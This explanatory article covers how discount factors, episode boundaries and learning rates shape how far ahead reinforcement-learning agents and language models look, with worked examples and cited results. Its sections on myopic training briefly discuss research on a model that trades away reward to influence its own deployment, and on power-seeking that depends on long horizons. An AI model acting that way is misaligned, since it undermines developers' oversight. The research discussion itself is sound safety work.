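# How discount factors, learning rates and uncertainty settings make trained agents short-sighted or far-sighted

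## What makes a trained agent short-sighted or far-sighted

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Rewards are numbers, and they often come late. A chess program, for example, may get its point for a win forty moves after the opening that made the win possible. A learning method therefore needs a rule for how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one, and another for how quickly new experience changes the agent's estimates. Engineers usually fix the numbers in these rules before training starts. These numbers are called meta-parameters, or hyperparameters, and they control how the agent learns rather than what it learns. Neuroscientists have proposed that chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine regulate similar quantities in animal brains.

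People call an agent short-sighted or far-sighted depending on how much the later consequences of its actions affect what it does. These terms cover at least five properties, and an engineer who sets one has not necessarily set the others.

### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes learning as an exchange of signals between an agent and its environment. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. In one example, a battery-powered office robot collects empty cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

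As a simpler example, a robot with a low battery stands in a corridor. A slow charging point one step to its left gives a reward of 4, and a fast one five steps to its right gives 10. No other step earns anything. The state is the robot's position, and the action is moving left or right. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one bounded run of interaction within which training assigns credit for rewards. Here, an episode ends when the robot docks, and the next starts from the same spot.

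What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Going left gives an immediate return of 4. Going right gives a reward of 10 on the fifth step, so its return is 10γ⁴. With γ = 0.9 that return is 6.56, so the robot does better to walk to the fast charger. With γ = 0.7 it is 2.40, so the near charger is better. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.795, even though the corridor, the chargers and the robot's abilities stay the same.

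The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. For the policy "always go right", with γ = 0.9, the position next to the fast charger has a value of 10, the one before it 9, then 8.1 and 7.29, and the starting point 6.56. A new robot knows none of these numbers. It can learn them by temporal-difference learning, which corrects one guess by means of the next:

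V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this update, s is the state the robot has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The term in brackets is the prediction error, δ, which is the gap between what the robot expected and what it then observed, including its new estimate of what lies ahead. Sutton and Barto compare this with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home but after 25 minutes is stuck on the highway and expects to need another 25. The commuter can correct the original estimate using the new estimate of 50 minutes, without waiting to get home.

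The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects at each update. *Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes it as a trade-off between quick learning and stable memory, since averaging over about N past experiences requires an α near 1/N, and an α close to 1 makes the agent forget quickly. In the same update, the discount factor sets how much the next state's value counts toward the current state's value.

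Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the robot walks right. On the first run, only the estimate for the last position before the charger changes, from 0 to 5. On the second run, the estimate one position earlier rises to 2.25, which is half of 0.9 × 5, and the last one rises to 7.5. Each run extends the fast charger's effect back by one position, so the estimate at the starting point doesn't change during the first four runs. Even if the designer has chosen a γ that favours the long walk, the estimate at the starting point won't reflect that until the fifth run.

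If γ = 0, the term for the next state vanishes and V(s) becomes a running average of the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic" and say agents become more farsighted as γ approaches 1. A common rule of thumb is that the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, is 1/(1−γ). This gives ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a little over three for γ = 0.7.

### Five meanings of "far-sighted"

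The discount factor in the training objective, the formula that training maximises, is the most familiar of the five. It gives rewards less weight the later they come, but removes later rewards entirely only if it is zero.

The optimisation horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards training credits to an action. It cannot extend past the end of the episode, so rewards after that point don't count at all. An endless run with γ = 0.9 and a ten-step episode with γ = 1 both give the first action a horizon of about ten steps, but the endless run still counts the eleventh reward at about a third of its size, while the ten-step episode excludes it.

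Where an episode begins and ends is less obvious for a language model than for a robot in a corridor. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on what trained models may come to pursue, defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward. By that definition, a single transcript can contain two episodes if the trainers score the model's check of its own work separately from the work itself. Several transcripts can also form one episode if the trainers give one score to their joint product.

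The size of a step also affects how far ahead an agent plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training with short horizons, treats a step as ending at a reward or at a response from the environment that the agent could react to. In one experiment, a language model writes a set of software tests as its first step and the program as its second. The "immediate reward" for the first step is a score for the whole set of tests, and the model can do a good deal of planning within that step.

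Search depth is how many steps ahead an agent looks when it chooses an action. A chess program typically builds a tree of possible continuations, estimates the value of the positions at the ends of the branches, and works back from those estimates to choose its next move. Strong programs may plan dozens of moves ahead this way within seconds or minutes, according to Sutton and Barto. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, had time to search only a few steps ahead, but this still improved its moves significantly. A designer can also limit search depth on purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead, on the grounds that overseers can more easily foresee the bad outcomes of short plans.

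A chess program can search deeply even though its optimisation horizon is only one game long. In the usual set-up, each game is an episode, and the program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. It may search thirty moves ahead, but the return for a move never includes results from later games. Training therefore doesn't reward the program for saving a surprise opening for a later opponent, as human players do in tournaments.

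The opposite combination is also possible. Once the corridor robot has learned good values with γ = 0.9, it needs to look only one step ahead. It compares 4 on the left with 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56 on the right, and sets off for a charger five steps away. Sutton and Barto explain that if the value function is optimal, a one-step search finds the actions that are best in the long run, because the values already account for everything that follows. They call this policy "greedy" with respect to the value function. Farquhar and colleagues use "greedy" differently, for an agent that maximises only the next reward, which is the most short-sighted objective possible.

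The discount factor also controls how immediate or long-term a temporal-difference learner's predictions are (De Asis, Bennett and Sutton, 2018, *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning*). In such a learner, predictions are hard to distinguish from preferences because the value function serves as both. The two become distinct once the agent has another model of the world. A robot could correctly forecast that it will be stranded by evening and still take the near charger because only the next reward affects its choice. An agent's knowledge of the distant future is therefore weak evidence that its choices take that future into account.

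The last meaning concerns the time preference of the goals the agent has learned, which is how much its choices show that it values an outcome less for coming later. This preference may differ from the γ used in training, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well and does not write the reward formula into the agent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent received rewards for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, not to seek the coin. If an agent can learn to pursue the wrong thing because two things always coincided in training, it can presumably learn the wrong time span in the same way.

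Redwood Research gives a case where the time spans do coincide. Trainers of language models commonly give a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals that reward. A model that cares only about the return on its current action will therefore behave exactly like one that cares about the whole episode's reward, and this training will not favour either. Redwood also considers a model that wants to influence how its developers later deploy it, a goal that extends beyond the episode. This model might give up some reward to gain that influence, but if earning high reward is also the best way to get deployed, it could behave much like the other two in training.

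### Myopic training and myopic agents

Most of the confusion in debates about short-sighted AI comes from using "myopic" for both a training method and the agent it produces. Myopic training credits an action only with immediate or near-term reward. A myopic agent behaves in a way that is insensitive to later consequences, however its designers trained it. An engineer can establish that training is myopic by reading the training code, but showing that an agent is myopic takes evidence about the agent itself.

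Farquhar and colleagues argue in favour of myopic training. Ordinary training looks for a policy that maximises the current reward plus the expected value of the next state. Their method drops the second term from the optimisation, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0 or the horizon to one step. This removes the incentive that training would otherwise give for multi-step schemes, but it does not guarantee that the resulting policy contains none. They point out that agents trained myopically can still have policies that work over longer stretches, much as language models trained to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time write coherent paragraphs.

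In *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sightedness as a safety property, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger also distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition. They hold that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. In their example, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Training that scores each episode separately favours pressing. An agent that doesn't press gives up reward now for the sake of later reward, which shows that it looks beyond the current episode.

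The button is informative because it lets actions in one episode affect the next, which training usually does not allow. When episodes are independent, an agent that cares about future episodes gains nothing by acting on that concern, and may be indistinguishable from an agent that does not care. Either agent could then behave well throughout training.

Xu and Hubinger observe that an agent could refrain from pressing the button for an entirely short-sighted reason, such as having the goal "do not press the button", and that some myopic goal will fit any sequence of actions. A single choice is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent is looking ahead. A better test is to change only the later consequence and see whether the choice changes. If the penalty in the next episode drops from 10 to zero, an agent that was looking ahead should start pressing, while one with a plain aversion to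 the button should not.

The same check works in the corridor. Imagine that trainers reward the robot at each step for copying a human operator who always walks to the fast charger. That is myopic training, since each step earns its own score on the spot, and yet the robot completes a five-step journey. Now switch off the fast charger and let the robot see that it is dead. A robot that has merely learned to copy steps will walk there anyway. If it turns back to the slow charger, it was heading for the charge all along, and it is not a myopic agent even though its training never credited a step with anything later. (Training with a long horizon can fail to produce foresight too: γ = 0.9 may leave a robot with nothing more than a habit of turning right.)

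Designers directly choose the discount factor and the episode length. They can cap search depth when the search is a separate piece of code, but it is much less clear how to cap planning that a neural network has learned to do internally. They can only indirectly influence what a large model can predict and the time preference of the goals it ends up with. Some arguments that capable agents will seek power rest on the assumption that the agent gives weight to the distant future, and proposals to train on immediate reward are meant to avoid building such an agent. Both depend on which of these properties a training setting controls, and how reliably.

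## The discount factor and how far ahead it makes an agent look

The rule of thumb for the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), comes from adding up the weights that an agent gives to future rewards. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at every step, for ever. The return is

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, where γ is less than 1. Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the endless stream is worth 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards.

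Rewards after the tenth step still count, however, and a large enough one can change the agent's choice from much further away. With γ = 0.9, an agent does better to give up 1 unit now for 1,000 units even if it has to wait 65 steps.

The half-life is often easier to picture. It is the delay h at which a reward's weight falls to one half, so γʰ = ½ and

h = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

For γ close to 1, this is about 0.7 times the effective horizon.

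| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Present worth of 2 units in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 1.81 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 1.98 |

The last column applies to a simple choice between 1 unit now and 2 units in ten steps. The agent should wait whenever 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which means a γ above about 0.933, the value that gives a half-life of exactly ten steps. Waiting is worth 0.97 at γ = 0.93 and 1.08 at γ = 0.94, so a change in the second decimal place reverses what the agent does. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) suggests setting γ to about 1 − 1/n when the goal is n steps away. For ten steps that gives 0.9, which is the right order of magnitude but too low for the agent to wait here.

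### Steps and seconds

A discount factor applies once per step, so how far ahead it makes an agent look depends on how long a step lasts. An agent with γ = 0.99 per second has a half-life of 69 seconds. With γ = 0.99 per day, the half-life is 69 days, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.99999988 per second. The per-second agent gives a reward one day away a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁷⁷, which is effectively zero.

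Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the length of a step into their definition. They describe OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, and they give its horizon in seconds of play:

H = T/(1−γ)

Here T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds, and a γ of about 0.9993 gives a horizon of 180 seconds. The program chose an action on every fourth frame. If it had acted on every frame with the same γ, its horizon would have been 45 seconds.

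### Plans that hold and plans that reverse

Weighting a reward k steps away by γᵏ is called exponential discounting, and it makes the relative weight of two rewards depend only on the time between them. Suppose the choice above lies 50 steps in the future, so the agent gets either 1 unit at step 50 or 2 units at step 60. The weights are γ⁵⁰ and γ⁶⁰, and their ratio is still γ¹⁰. An agent with γ = 0.95 plans to wait, and it still prefers to wait when step 50 arrives. The passage of time alone gives it no reason to change its plan, though new information can.

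Hyperbolic discounting instead uses the weight 1/(1+κk), where κ sets the steepness. This curve falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. With κ = 0.2, the small reward has a present value of 0.20 twenty steps before it is due and the larger, later one has 0.29, so the agent plans to wait. Five steps before, both are worth 0.50. When the small reward becomes available, it is worth 1 and the larger one only 0.67, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the small one, although it has learned nothing new. By its earlier valuation, the agent could do better if it committed in advance to waiting.

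The temporal-difference update depends on the exponential form. It multiplies the next state's value by a single number, γ, which works because one step of delay shrinks the weight of every later reward by the same factor. With hyperbolic weights the factor differs for each delay, so no single number will do. (Hyperbolic weights need not be a mistake, since some kinds of uncertainty about the future can produce them.)

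### When raising the discount factor stops changing behaviour

The corridor robot should walk to the fast charger at any γ above about 0.795. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.999 makes its effective horizon 200 times longer but does not change where it should go.

In 1962, David Blackwell described policies that remain optimal for every γ close enough to 1, which are called Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik, in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which any policy that is optimal for a given γ is also Blackwell optimal. They prove that this threshold exists in every decision process with finitely many states and actions. Above it, the best discounted policy also earns the highest long-run average reward per step, so an engineer who wants the best average can in principle solve a discounted problem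 instead.

The threshold depends on the task and can be anywhere below 1. Suppose a pot of money grows by 1 unit at every step and the agent can take it once. At γ = 0.9 the agent should take the pot after about 10 steps, at 0.99 after about 100, and at 0.999 after about 1,000. If the pot can grow for ever, there are infinitely many states and no threshold, so every increase in γ makes the agent wait longer. If the pot stops growing at 100 units, the threshold is 0.99, and the agent behaves the same way at any higher γ. A longer horizon therefore changes what an agent does only when the task offers a later reward worth the extra wait.

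General guarantees offer little help in choosing γ. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) derive a worst-case bound on how close to 1 the threshold can lie. Even for a problem with ten states, the bound allows the threshold to be within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a γ that close to 1 to exactly 1. The corridor shows that thresholds can be much further from 1, but an engineer who doesn't know the threshold has to search for a good γ by experiment.

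### Why high discount factors make learning harder

The optimal policy would be fine if designers always set γ just below 1, but the agent has to learn the values, and several problems arise in learning them as γ rises.

One difficulty with a high discount factor is the scale of the values. If rewards average about 1, values are around 1/(1−γ), or 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The prediction error is then the difference between two numbers near 1,000, plus a reward of about 1. As OIST points out, the change in the value estimates therefore affects this error far more than the reward does. An error of half a percent in either estimate is five times as large as the reward.

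The gap between good and bad actions also shrinks as γ approaches 1. When the corridor robot is next to the fast charger, stepping right earns 10, while stepping away and coming back earns 10γ². With γ = 0.9 the detour earns 1.9 units less, a difference large enough to show up in a rough estimate. With γ = 0.999 it earns only 0.02 less. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) lists these shrinking gaps, along with more complicated value functions, as possible reasons why problems with large discount factors are generally harder to solve.

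*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an unusually clean case. The agent picks candidate materials one after another, and its reward is the improvement in score over the previous pick. A good pick raises the present reward but leaves less room for improvement at the next step. The part of the prediction error that depends on the agent's choice works out as

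δ = (1−γ)[R(a) − μ]

where R(a) is the chosen candidate's score and μ is the average score. At γ = 0.99, only a hundredth of the difference between a good pick and an average one is left. The value function explained 92–94% of the variation in its training targets, yet the policy did not improve much. Under a different setting the value function fitted less well and the policy got better. The actual updates need not have been a hundred times smaller, because the training algorithm rescales its signals, and the effect depends on this particular reward. Still, an accurate value function evidently does not guarantee that the agent can tell which actions are good.

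Deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the value of each possible action, often become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) presents a version that in principle works with any γ. In practice, learning could stall when γ was above roughly 0.9999 because the signal was no larger than the noise from the updates, and the experiments, which used Atari video games, kept γ between 0.99 and 0.9998. Within that range, the method solved several games that simpler variants could not. A larger γ did not always help, because the network then had to predict distant rewards that were often irrelevant to the task.

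*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found the same trade-off in an agent that adjusts an optimisation algorithm while the algorithm runs. Larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable. When data are scarce, a small γ can produce a better policy than a large one. According to *AdaGamma* (2026), most deep reinforcement learning uses one fixed γ throughout. *AdaGamma* instead has the agent learn a discount factor that varies from state to state.

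### Two game-playing systems that changed γ during training

An agent can also start with a low γ while its estimates are poor and move to a higher one later. François-Lavet and colleagues proposed raising γ gradually to its final value to speed up learning (*How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2015).

OpenAI Five did this on a large scale. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 of the program's steps. Over ten months of training, Berner and colleagues raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the later discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.999841, which matches the 840 seconds. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away has a weight of about three ten-millionths. With 840 seconds it has about 4%. (The program also received smaller rewards along the way, such as for gathering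 resources, so it did not have to learn from the distant win alone.)

Training traced errors back through only 16 steps of the network's activity, about 2.1 seconds of play. The agent had to learn about more distant rewards through its value estimates, much as in the corridor.

To test the effect of the horizon on its own, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains tapered off. They used a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. The experiment shows that a skilled agent can benefit from a longer horizon, but not that raising γ gradually works better than starting with a high value. A second agent, Rerun, trained with a horizon that rose only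 from 180 to 360 seconds, and it still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun had the advantage of a training environment that was no longer changing, but its success suggests that the 840-second horizon was not essential.

DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) chose its discount factor automatically. It contained 32 policies, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and different degrees of exploration. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and increasingly favours those that bring the most reward, picked the policy to use. Agent57 was the first program of its kind to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a widely used collection.

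The skiing game shows why a single γ does not suit every game. Each gate the player misses adds five seconds to the final time, but the only reward comes at the end. An earlier program called R2D2 beat the human benchmark at skiing when the researchers fixed γ at 0.9999, but with that setting across the full set of games it became very unstable and performed worse. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion for skiing. The researchers attribute this to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more and so requires more data.

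In four games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, Agent57 first favoured low discount factors and then moved to higher ones. We would expect this if long horizons become useful only once an agent has some skill. However, each policy paired a discount factor with an exploration rate, and the policies with higher discount factors explored less, so a benefit from exploring less could also explain the shift.

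The bandit evaluated every policy by its total undiscounted score, so the designers' objective contained no discount and γ was a tool for learning. A designer who cares about the whole game may still train an agent with a horizon of 100 steps.

### Language models: no discount and a hard boundary

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, which means no discounting, and that researchers rarely try other values. Engineers can leave discounting out because a response always ends, so the sum of its rewards stays finite.

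When γ = 1, the formula 1/(1−γ) gives an infinite horizon, so only the end of the episode limits how far ahead training looks, whereas γ sets that limit in an endless task. A consequence that affects the score counts in full even if it comes 30,000 tokens later. The model partly determines where the episode ends, since a response normally ends when the model produces a special end token.

If γ is below 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the agent has no smaller, earlier reward to choose, unlike in the corridor. The discount makes the same success worth less the longer it takes, so it acts as a penalty on episode length.

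Ayoub and colleagues, at Amazon and the University of Alberta, used this charge to make models reason more briefly. Their reward for an answer is

R = γᴷ × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + a reward for correct formatting

where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. They did not discount the formatting reward or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted whole responses, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large changes to the model between updates, since a model under pressure to be brief can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

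For γ near 1, the expected discounted reward for correctness is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones. Accuracy dominates and length breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, when a checker marks each answer simply right or wrong, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct answers.

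A lower γ can favour shorter reasoning even when it is less accurate. Suppose a model can reason for 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 400 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The longer reasoning earns more discounted reward on average only if γ is above about 0.9996. At 0.999, which would give a long horizon in many video games, the model does better to give the quick, less reliable answer.

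The experiments compared discounted and undiscounted training on four models, using tests of mathematics.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted (%) | Mean length, undiscounted → discounted (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
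| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 → 59.5 | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 → 27.4 | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 → 61.0 | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 → 29.9 | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 |

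Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed within a point or so. The larger gains in accuracy deserve some caution because AIME has only 30 problems, and Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two extra problems per run. Among the γ settings that matched undiscounted accuracy in training, the researchers reported the one with the shortest responses, so the table shows that a suitable γ exists for these models, but it doesn't show that discounting is harmless in general. When they varied γ for a fifth model, Qwen3 1.7B, on the GSM8K test, lower values reliably shortened its responses but could reduce its accuracy.

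### Discounting by the turn

A model acting as an agent works in turns. In each turn, it issues a command to some software and reads the result. Discounting practice for these agents varies more than the survey's "nearly all" suggests. *T²PO* (2026), which presents a method for training them, calls discounting over turns a standard approach.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether discounting future rewards helps when training language models as agents. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. After every turn, their method reruns the checks that define success and rewards the model for any it has newly passed. They trained the models with γ = 0.95 per turn and again with γ = 1 (no discount), three times for each setting. Removing the discount raised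 the share of tasks completed from 68.5% to 71.5% in the smallest model, from 68.2% to 78.2% in the middle one and from 65.1% to 78.7% in the largest. The smallest model's gain is about as large as the variation between runs, but the other two gains are much larger than that variation.

They explain the loss as a "length tax". If the model adds a turn that changes nothing, every earlier turn loses a fraction 1−γ of the discounted value of the rewards still to come, which is 5% at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the model wasted the turn or used it to look up something it needed. When every attempt at a task had succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92–94% of cases. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that was true in only 5–16% of cases.

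The models learned to use fewer turns. On hard tasks, the middle-sized model took 24 turns on average instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. On easy tasks, its success rate fell from 95.2% to 88.6%. Ma and colleagues say that easy tasks were almost unaffected, which is true for the smallest model but not for this one.

This outcome is worse than in the mathematics experiments, and the choice of γ probably accounts for much of the difference. Ayoub and colleagues searched for a value that preserved accuracy, whereas Ma and colleagues tested only the default value from an earlier method. The mathematical reasoning may also have contained more padding, while many of the AppWorld turns were necessary. The strength of the discounting can't be judged from γ alone, because it depends on whether γ applies per turn or per token. If a turn runs to 500 tokens, 0.95 per turn is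 equivalent to about 0.9999 per token, which looks very mild.

Neither kind of discount determines how a model weighs next year against today. Suppose a user asks whether to take £1,000 now or £2,000 in ten years. "Take it now" and "wait for it" are about equally long, so a per-token discount favours neither. Setting an alarm for tomorrow and scheduling a payment for next year each take an agent one turn, so a per-turn discount applies equally to both. Shorter reasoning could still change the advice if the model cut the part that works through later consequences, but researchers would have to examine the advice itself to find out. Any weight the model gives to next year must come from elsewhere, such as its pretraining text or graders who reward advice for its long-run merits.

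## How the learning rate limits the horizon an agent learns

An agent with γ near 1 can still act short-sightedly while it is still learning. The discount factor determines what its value estimates will be once learning has finished. Until then, the agent acts on its current estimates, which may not yet reflect a distant reward, as happened with the corridor robot in its first four runs. How long it takes for the estimates to reflect the reward depends mainly on the learning rate, α, and can be calculated exactly in one simple case.

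### A chain with one reward at the end

Suppose an agent walks along a row of states, always in the same direction, and gets a reward of 1 when it leaves the last one. All its value estimates start at 0. After every step, it applies the one-step temporal-difference update to the state it just left. Vₖ(d) is its value estimate after k episodes for the state d steps before the last.

The last state leads straight to the reward, so each episode closes a fraction α of the remaining gap:

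Vₖ₊₁(0) = (1−α)Vₖ(0) + α

An earlier state earns nothing itself, so its estimate can only change through its neighbour's:

Vₖ₊₁(d) = (1−α)Vₖ(d) + αγVₖ(d−1)

The agent updates states in the order it visits them, so the neighbour's estimate on the right is still the one from the previous episode.

Coin tosses follow the same pattern. Take a coin that lands heads with probability α. There are two ways to have at least d+1 heads after k+1 tosses. Either the last toss is tails and the first k tosses already gave d+1, or the last toss is heads and the first k gave at least d. Those two cases match the two terms of the update, so

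Vₖ(d) = γᵈ · P(Binomial(k, α) ≥ d+1)

The correct value is γᵈ, and the probability is the fraction of it that the agent has learned. On average, k tosses give αk heads, so this fraction is close to 1 for states much less than αk steps from the end and close to 0 for states much more than αk steps from it. The learned horizon therefore grows roughly as αk, whatever the value of γ.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the correct value 20 steps before the last state is 0.82. After 100 episodes the agent's estimate is only about 0.0007, because it is proportional to the chance of getting at least 21 heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and the average is 10. The estimate is 0.36 after 200 episodes and very close to 0.82 after 400. A fully trained agent would have an estimate as low as the one after 100 episodes only if its γ were about 0.69, a horizon of around three steps.

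Suppose that state also has an exit that pays 0.1 immediately. The agent should ignore it, but its estimated value of walking on passes 0.1 only after about 160 full walks. If it starts taking the exit before then, it stops walking the chain and the estimates stop improving. Only exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that look worse, will correct the mistake.

Delayed penalties take just as long to learn. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) notes that when an action brings an immediate reward and a later punishment, the agent must repeat the sequence before the punishment affects its estimate of the action. This overestimate tends to correct itself, because the agent keeps taking the action and being punished. An agent that underrates a long walk stops taking it, so that error can persist.

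### Carrying a reward back more than one step

Updating the states in reverse order, starting from the end of each episode, helps only slightly. At α = 0.1, the agent learns the value of the state 20 steps back about 20 episodes sooner, out of about 200. Each state's estimate still moves only a tenth of the way to its target per episode, so the information shrinks with each step back.

Using fewer links works much better. An n-step return adds up the next n rewards, then uses an estimate for the rest. An online textbook from the University of Queensland describes it as a middle ground between one-step updates and updates that wait for the whole episode. With n = 5, the reward reaches the state 20 steps back in five links instead of 21, and after 100 episodes the estimate is 0.80 instead of 0.0007. If the agent uses the return from the whole episode, there is only one link, and the learning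 rate slows learning about near and distant rewards equally.

Eligibility traces have a similar effect. Each state the agent visits gets a marker of 1, which is multiplied by γλ at every later step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Every prediction error updates all the marked states in proportion to their markers. DTU Compute's *Lecture 12 handout* (2025) shows that an error n steps after a visit changes the visited state's estimate with weight (γλ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.9, the estimate for the state 20 steps back is about 0.01 after one episode, roughly fifteen times its value after a hundred episodes of one-step updates.

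Because of this fading, a long enough delay still slows learning. With λ = 0.9 the reward travels back about ten steps per link on average, so a delay of 200 steps needs about as many links as 20 steps did before. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, emphasises that the weight (γλ)ᵏ falls exponentially with the delay k. That weight describes a single update, and repeated episodes can build up the estimate much faster than it suggests. For a fixed learning rate and an agent that always takes the same path, *RUDDER* also shows that the number of updates needed grows only somewhat faster than the square of the delay. This is consistent with the chain, where an agent needs about d/α episodes of d updates each, or d²/α updates in total.

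A drawback of longer returns is that they vary more from one episode to the next, because they include all the chance events along the way. Delay may not be the main obstacle when an agent rarely finds the reward. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that has to end up near a target. In the paper's simplest case, learning slows exponentially with the square of the distance between the target and where the learner currently ends up.

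### Speed against stability

A large α carries rewards back faster, and α = 1 works best in the chain because nothing there is random. The agent learns each value exactly, one state per episode, so it has the value of the state 20 steps back after 21 episodes. Engineers use a smaller α for tasks that involve randomness.

The learning rate also sets the length of the agent's memory, which is about 1/α samples. Each estimate is a weighted average of past targets, in which the latest has weight α, the one before it α(1−α), then α(1−α)², and so on. The factor 1−α discounts past targets in the same way that γ discounts future rewards. An agent with α = 0.1 relies mostly on its last ten or so visits to a state.

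Suppose the reward at the end of the chain is 10 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 1.

| Learning rate | Memory (samples) | Episodes until the average estimate 20 steps back reaches half its final value | Standard deviation of the last state's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 41 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 207 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2,067 | 0.21 |

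At α = 0.5, the error in the last state's estimate is typically larger than the value being estimated. An agent comparing two routes would keep switching its preference to whichever had recently produced a reward. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same trade-off, in which small learning rates make learning slow and large ones make it oscillate.

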